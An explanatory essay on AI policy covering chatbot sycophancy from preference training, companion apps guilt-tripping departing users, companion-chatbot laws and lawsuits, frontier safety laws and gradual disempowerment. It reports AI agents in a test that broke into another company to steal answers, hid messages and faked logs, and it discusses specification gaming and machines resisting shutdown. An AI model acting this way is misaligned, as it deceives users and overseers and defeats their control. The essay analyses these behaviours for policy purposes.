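Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA had induced "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That seems too strong, since his secretary could have wanted privacy without believing anything false. Later experiments suggest that people respond socially to machines without being confused about what the machines are. In 1999 Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer's performance more favorably when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, much as they might be polite to a person's face.

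Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, hold ongoing, humanlike conversations that can meet some of a person's social needs. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for companionship. These systems are far more capable than ELIZA, and their makers have commercial reasons to make them pleasant to talk to.

### How approval becomes flattery

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot.

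Suppose a chatbot can give either a flattering answer or a candid one, and at first gives each half the time. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, the odds in its favor are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the standard mathematical version of this training, where β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result for the chatbot is

odds of flattery after training = odds before training × 1.5^(1/β)

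If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot flatters people 98% of the time, even though the raters chose candor 40% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and it also rewards other qualities, such as accuracy. Still, the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and raters do seem to prefer sycophantic answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

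Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising benefit when people come back. Memory of earlier conversations makes a chatbot more useful, but it also makes the chatbot feel more like a friend and harder to replace. Some companion apps also try to keep users from leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the chatbot responded to more than a third of them with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics did not make people enjoy the conversation more, but they increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly by making them curious or angry.

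### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too agreeable. The updated model praised bad ideas, endorsed users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI admitted that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", words that Florida later quoted in a lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

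OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and most users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

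Whether this was a malfunction depends on which specification one uses. The update departed from OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. But the model did what the new reward encouraged, only too well, and it passed the tests OpenAI had chosen for deciding whether to release it.

Engineering could fix the flattery that everyone recognized as a fault. OpenAI restored the previous version and said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release. Milder flattery that users enjoy and nobody reports is harder to fix. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. The protesters knew that GPT-4o was a model, since they asked for it by version number.

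### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

The largest early experiment on this came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, forming nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their dependence from 1 to 5.

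Talking about personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, though its advantages faded at high levels of use. The most widely reported result was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

That last result does not show that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers randomized the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, which is much less than devoted companion users chat.

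*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or, as a control, to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, Replika had no significant effect on people's social lives. Participants who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more. The study did not randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed to each person, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it indicates that the average could hide effects on the people who are most attached.

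There is also good evidence that chatbots can comfort lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an experiment in which people felt less lonely right after a chatbot session than before it on each of seven days. Their loneliness also fell over the week, but so did that of a control group that did not use the chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused that decline. Better evidence is that people who had just used the chatbot were less lonely than the control group on most days. However, the researchers analyzed only people who completed all seven days, and those who disliked the chatbot may have dropped out. In another experiment in the paper, a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube.

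These findings are compatible. Conversations with a chatbot can make someone feel better for an evening without improving their social life, and they might slowly make it worse if they replace calls to friends. A three-week trial of ten minutes a day would probably miss that change.

### What flattery does to judgment

The evidence that flattery does harm is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to receive it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people giving advice did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

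The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who talked to the flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

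The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, and some participants may have called their friend anyway the next day. But the results together are worrying, because the ratings developers collect would reward the version that gave worse advice. A company that trained its chatbot to be more candid could lose users to a rival that did not.

Knowing that the adviser was a machine offered little protection. A later version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026, found that the effects persisted when the researchers accounted for whether participants thought the answers came from a person or an AI.

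### What a reminder can do

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024) that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. Disclosure therefore matters a great deal to someone who would otherwise be deceived, for instance on a dating site, but it also reduces the comfort people get from the replies.

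Most companion users chose to download a chatbot, so a reminder that it is a machine usually tells them something they already know. Knowing it may even be part of the attraction. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed that a computer controlled it were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who believed that a person did. In a study of 98 people, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) found that participants benefited about equally from talking about their feelings whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases.

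Reminders might even hurt some users. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that a reminder could deepen an isolated person's distress by emphasizing that their only confidant is not real, or is out of reach. They also suggest it could encourage people to confide more, for the reason Lucas's experiment illustrates. Their argument draws on related research and individual cases, so it shows that lawmakers should test reminders, but not that reminders usually do harm.

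Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, which agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. According to *The New York Times*, he knew that the character was not a real person, and a line above every chat told users that everything the characters said was made up.

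Laws now require companion chatbots to interrupt long conversations with reminders, but there seems to be little direct evidence on how these reminders affect users who may already be attached. A companion app could gather this evidence fairly easily by randomly varying how often users see a reminder and what it says, then comparing their sleep, time with other people and dependence on the app a few months later. The trial should also test "this is not a person" separately from "you have been here for three hours". Lawmakers often combine these messages, but their effects could be quite different, since the second at least tells people something they may have lost track of.

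### What the laws require

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect in January 2027. The table lists their main duties by type.

| | New York | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | A notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; for known minors, a notice in any case and a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | A notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors |
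| Safety engineering | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and refer users to crisis services | A similar protocol |
| Limits on design | None | For known minors, reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | For minors, limits on sexual content and on techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as excessive praise or guilt when a user tries to leave |

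The three-hour interval applies to a continuing conversation, so someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would see only New York's opening notice. No participant in the MIT trial averaged three hours of ChatGPT use a day.

Crisis protocols are much more likely to save lives than reminders that a chatbot is a machine. A person who writes about suicide needs a reply that does not encourage it and a quick way to reach help, and developers can test for both. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high one could mean that a chatbot detects distress well or that many of its users are distressed. It also does not show whether anyone called the helpline.

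Lawmakers have been most hesitant to regulate design. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or otherwise encouraging more use. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought its limits were so broad that they amounted to a ban on minors using these products.

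Washington's law addresses the mechanism, but only for minors, and "excessive praise" will be difficult to define because a child who has finished hard homework deserves some praise. Attempts to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye are easier to identify, and De Freitas and colleagues' audit shows that outsiders can test for them by trying to leave many conversations and reading the replies.

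### The lawsuits against OpenAI

States have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI in early 2026 was the first such state action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. That month, 42 states also subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, Harvey reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

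On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas also sued that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Many of the eight states' allegations concern safeguards that failed or were missing. The states allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves, helped people plan violence and gave dangerous medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that some complaints also describe guardrails as easy to get around. West Virginia's attorney general said that ChatGPT had no guardrails for conversations about suicide or self-harm (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in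 Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). OpenAI does not want ChatGPT to do any of these things, so the allegations, if true, describe malfunctions, and better engineering is the right response.

Other allegations concern features that worked. Arizona's complaint, quoted in Kampmark's *Defective Products* (2026), describes ChatGPT as "[p]urposely designed to be overly agreeable and to feign human compassion". The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic and had it imitate emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. In a private suit reported in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*,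 a plaintiff who had a psychotic episode in 2025 blames GPT-4o's "emotionally immersive features", including its persistent memory.

It is hard to prove that a company intended such effects. OpenAI can point out that its rules prohibited sycophancy and that it withdrew the worst update within days. The states can answer that it trained its models on users' approval and should have foreseen the result. Intent would have been easier to prove in an earlier case involving Meta. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about internal Meta documents. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), these documents authorized Meta's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", so a chatbot that did so was following its written specification.

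OpenAI's reply to the October suits deals mainly with safeguards. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding to features such as parental controls and break reminders. It also wants industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

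In court, OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. The second argument could be true in many cases without excusing the company, because a safeguard against suicide is meant mainly for people in crisis.

The suits rely mostly on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers about a product. New Mexico used it to win $942 million from Meta. But a company can stop misleading people by changing what it says without changing the product. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a chatbot that tends to agree with users and that some find hard to give up, it would weaken the deception claim without making anyone less dependent.

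The states therefore want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, and they claim it is a public nuisance because it endangers residents' health, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December 2025, attorneys general had asked AI companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to California Insider's *Tech companies should curb sycophantic and delusional AI outputs, attorneys general say*. That demand addresses the source of the alleged harm more directly than any warning does.

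### If every crisis safeguard worked

Suppose Martin, a 58-year-old widower in New York, talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening. He sees the notice that it is not human, which he knew when he subscribed. He never mentions suicide, so the crisis protocol never activates. When he describes a quarrel with his daughter, the chatbot agrees that she was unfair, and he puts off calling her. Some months later he stops going to his choir because he would rather stay home and talk to the chatbot. No single message was dangerous, and the company obeyed New York's law.

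The chatbot has not necessarily made Martin worse off overall. If he would otherwise have spent those evenings alone in front of the television, he may well be happier. He could also reasonably prefer the chatbot to the choir. Adults are free to spend their evenings with novels or dogs, and nobody thinks dog owners need a reminder every three hours that their dogs don't understand what they say.

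But in choosing to talk to a machine, Martin did not agree to everything it does. He did not ask to feel guilty when he says goodnight, or to get bad advice about his daughter. If he is like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, he will mistake the chatbot's flattery for good advice. A more informative notice could warn him that the chatbot tends to take his side, but he would still have to remember this during a quarrel, when he most wants to hear that he is right.

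A ban on chatbots using guilt and similar tactics when users say goodbye would be easy to justify for adults as well as children, because it would take away almost nothing that users want. Rules about flattery are harder to justify. Developers could measure how often a chatbot sides with users who are clearly in the wrong, and regulators could require them to keep that rate low, which would also protect candid companies from losing customers to flattering ones. Some adults would object that they want encouragement, not judgment. A company could let them choose a more supportive style but keep candor as the default, at least for advice about other people, since those people have no say in the chatbot's settings.

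Warmth is harder still, because it both comforts Martin and keeps him at home. No test can separate the two effects within a single conversation, and the right amount of warmth is probably different for a man who has just lost his wife than for the same man three years later. An adult can reasonably judge the right amount for himself, as long as the company doesn't use what it knows about him to influence his decision. Teenagers have less experience to judge with and are still learning to be friends with people who sometimes disagree with them, so Washington had good reason to start its design limits with teenagers.

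## Frontier AI safety laws and harms from obedient systems

Companion laws cover one kind of product, but California, New York and the European Union have also written rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build chatbots, coding tools and many other products. These rules combine the two usual remedies by requiring developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to take measures to reduce them. Lawmakers mostly had disasters in mind, such as a biological attack planned with AI or a model that escapes its developer's control. The rules help much less when AI systems do what their owners ask and people still end up worse off.

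### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The maximum penalty, according to the law firm O'Melveny, is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer in this group.

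The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
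- a model evading the control of its developer or user

If a model's bad medical advice seriously injured 60 patients in 60 hospitals, the injuries would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because they would be 60 separate incidents and because bad advice is not on the law's list of covered conduct.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, signed in March 2026, aligns key definitions with those in California's law and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

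The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly. It covers significant effects on the European market that can spread at scale and that come from a powerful model's reach or its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code requires them to always examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

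| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
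| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Safety measures | Those in the developer's own framework | Much the same | Tests, safeguards and security, and no release unless the developer finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | In use, and the Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August |

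The EU code requires more engineering than the state laws do, but all three largely let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach for California. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise, and that the law should produce evidence for better rules later while government checks the companies' claims. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

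### Attempts to override the states

The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

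Congress does have that power. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have restricted state rules for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike SB 53, it would also authorize federal emergency orders. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), these orders could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

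In November Trahan proposed that the bill set only a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves that version's chances there. But pressure on the states can work without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker, notice-based one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

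### Stealing the answers to a test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a large group of AI agents a cybersecurity test inside its systems. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and they faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

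A California official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's reporting categories require deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. One category requires none of these and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The faked logs might seem to fit this category, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

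The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed the attack and let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this dependence on luck and goodwill, saying that California would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish an annual report on the incidents it hears about, but Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news organization CalMatters, notes that the report will not name the models involved.

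The attack led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a public registry of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Newsom also ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

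A lower reporting threshold would be an improvement because regulators could learn from a failure before it kills anyone. But it would not explain why the agents attacked another company to pass a test.

### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this kind of failure in 1960, in an article in *Science* on the consequences of automation. If people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learns to win a war game. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what a country wants, the machine could win on points at the cost of the country's survival. People could not count on correcting it in time, because machines work much faster than they do.

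Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this the centre of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. People nearly always leave something they care about out of the objective, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out for even a slight gain in what they included. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because a robot told only to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is off.

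Suppose a phone company tells an AI agent to halve the number of customer complaints. The agent moves the complaint form behind six menus, and complaints fall by 70%. It has met its written specification and would get full marks on a test that counts complaints. A more capable agent would hide the form more effectively. OpenAI's agents are a less clear-cut example. They were pursuing a good score, but anyone would have understood that they should not break into another company to get one.

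Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, treat such cases as engineering problems. They start from the view that a written objective is only evidence of what someone wants. On this view, the specification includes what was left unwritten, so an agent that hides the form is malfunctioning. Researchers try to teach models the unwritten part from people's choices, ratings of answers and written principles, although training on ratings can itself go wrong, as companion chatbots show.

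Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about their objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out why this could help in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let *U* be the value of a planned action to the user, which the machine does not know exactly. The machine can act, switch itself off, or wait for the user to allow or stop the action. If the user always judges correctly, then

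E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Suppose the phone company's agent estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the company and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the manager would stop the bad plan. If the agent were certain that its plan was good, waiting would be no better than acting at once.

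The result depends on the user noticing what is wrong, and a manager may not understand a plan from a very capable system. Even so, engineering can repair some harms that seem inevitable once a system has a bad objective, because a machine can help its user discover that the objective was bad.

It doesn't extend to objectives the user is happy with. If the manager wanted the form hidden, an agent aligned with the manager would hide it. The bank in the first section would likewise approve its loan model's plan to find customers who pay late. A developer could make its models refuse to serve users in ways that harm others, as developers already do for some requests. But then someone has to decide which profitable plans are unacceptable, which is a different problem from inferring what the user wants.

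The frontier laws cover misspecified objectives only when the harm could be catastrophic. California's legislature listed loss of control among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and the EU code requires every signatory to assess that risk. The harm from an agent that hides a complaint form is far below either law's threshold, and ordinary consumer law would probably deal with it better.

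### Harm without a faulty system

*Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, argues that debates about AI concentrate too much on accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where somebody made a mistake or meant to do damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people act. Historians have argued, for example, that railways helped bring about the First World War by rewarding countries that mobilized first. The trains ran properly and the generals used them as intended. Similarly, if AI became good enough at finding submarines, a country could fear losing its nuclear deterrent and feel pressure to strike early.

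In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this way of thinking to ordinary economic and political life. They begin by arguing that institutions serve people partly because of voting and law, but also because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all strike, quit or refuse.

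Next, AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for more and more of this work. A company that keeps its staff loses customers to rivals that don't, and a government that keeps slow human officials falls behind other governments. Each replacement can make sense for the institution that makes it, but together they reduce what people can withhold, which weakens one of the pressures that made institutions responsive.

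If a government raised $80 billion a year from wages and $20 billion from companies that own data centers, a strike that stopped a tenth of all human work for a year would cost it $8 billion and close schools and power stations. If AI took over most of the work and the two amounts were reversed, the same strike would cost the government $2 billion, and the power stations would keep running. The government would then have less reason to listen to the strikers and more reason to listen to the data centers' owners.

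Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another. Companies that depend less on people can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, while AI systems produce more of the culture that shapes what people ask for. In the worst case, even if every AI system obeys its owner, people permanently lose the ability to influence their societies, and perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

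SB 53 has no way to record harm of this kind, which involves no single incident and consists of lost wages and influence rather than deaths, injuries or property damage. The law draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, named three types of risk: malicious use, failure, and systemic effects such as job displacement. The legislature's findings mention only the first two.

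The EU's definition is wide enough in principle, because it refers to society as a whole. The code includes concentration of power and risks to economic security and democratic processes among the risks that developers can consider. But each developer assesses its own model, and could truthfully report that this model alone will not make anyone powerless. The same difficulty arises when lenders all buy the same software.

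### Would people really lose their influence?

One objection is that AI systems aligned with their users would prevent this loss of influence. If everyone had a capable and loyal adviser, people would learn early that it was happening and could get help organizing against it. Past workers facing new machines had no such help, so there is good reason to expect less passivity than Kulveit and colleagues describe.

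Still, knowing about a problem does not solve it if nobody can afford to act alone. Honest advisers might tell each of ten competing companies that replacing its staff will weaken democracy a little, and that refusing will bankrupt it. All ten would probably replace their staff. AI could help them negotiate an agreement and check that everyone keeps to it, but the companies that gain most from the change would also have the best advisers.

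The other main objection is that people can have power without being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most democracies they vote, own property and receive large public pensions. Ownership could protect other people in the same way. If AI makes a society much richer, even a modest share of the wealth could support everyone comfortably.

The comparison with pensioners is less reassuring than it looks, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves. Their rights also depend on human judges, officials and police officers, who can refuse an unlawful order. Shares and savings are very unevenly distributed, so someone who lives on wages could lose that income without gaining dividends.

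Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway became rich from oil after it had become a stable democracy, and stayed one. This evidence counts against treating disempowerment as inevitable. It also suggests that countries should secure voting rights, ownership and independent courts before they come to depend on AI, because people will have less leverage to demand them later.

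### What the employment figures can tell us

If the argument is right, institutions will need people less, and employment is an obvious place to look for early signs. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among American workers in the most exposed occupations, but some sign that employers were hiring fewer young people into them.

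These results do not show that people in general are becoming unnecessary. They are compatible with employers changing whom they hire first, and interest rates or earlier overhiring may explain some of the decline among young workers. Singer and colleagues also describe striking advances in AI in the year after SB 53 passed, so a study of how chatbots affected jobs in 2024 is a poor guide to the effects of agents in 2027.

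Better information about AI's effect on jobs would help. In its analysis of SB 951, a 2026 bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that policymakers lack reliable data on how much AI contributes to layoffs, hiring freezes and the permanent loss of occupations. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 30. It requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

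Layoff notices will miss some of the change. A company that leaves 60 vacancies unfilled because AI agents now do the work has not laid anyone off, and the studies find the clearest signs of change in hiring. An executive order from May 2026 may help fill this gap. The law firm Reed Smith lists twice-yearly employer reporting on AI's role in hiring among the order's main directives. The order also calls for a public dashboard tracking disruption by industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom unveils AI order aimed at protecting workers from job disruption*. But employers will have to judge the cause themselves. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, while others may avoid mentioning AI's role.

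Kulveit and colleagues worry about more than jobs. Several other facts would help test their argument, and governments could collect most of them without knowing anything about how a model works.

| Fact to disclose | Who has it | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut or left unfilled because of AI | Employers | Whether companies need fewer people |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Finance ministries | How much governments depend on workers |
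| Public decisions that AI makes or drafts | Government agencies | Where officials can no longer refuse or object |
| Ownership of AI companies and data centers | Companies and securities regulators | Whether people who lose wages gain other income |

Voters could use such figures to decide when to tax data centers more heavily, spread ownership or reserve certain public decisions for humans. A company reading the same figures would learn that its rivals were replacing their staff, and might speed up its own plans to do so.

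## How transparency and engineering obstruct each other, and whether they delay reform

Disclosure can have side effects. Publishing how fast companies are replacing their staff might speed up the change, and publishing how a fraud model works may make the model less accurate. Engineering can also limit transparency, because protecting a system from abuse often means keeping parts of it secret. Some critics also think that transparency and engineering, even when they succeed, help keep systems in use that should not exist.

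### Publishing the rules of a fraud model

Suppose 1,000 people receive a higher benefit because they have told an agency that they live alone, but 100 of them live with a partner at another address, so their official homes use very little water. The agency investigates everyone whose water use falls below a certain level, then publishes this rule.

| | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
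|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| After publication | 20 | 60 | 25% |

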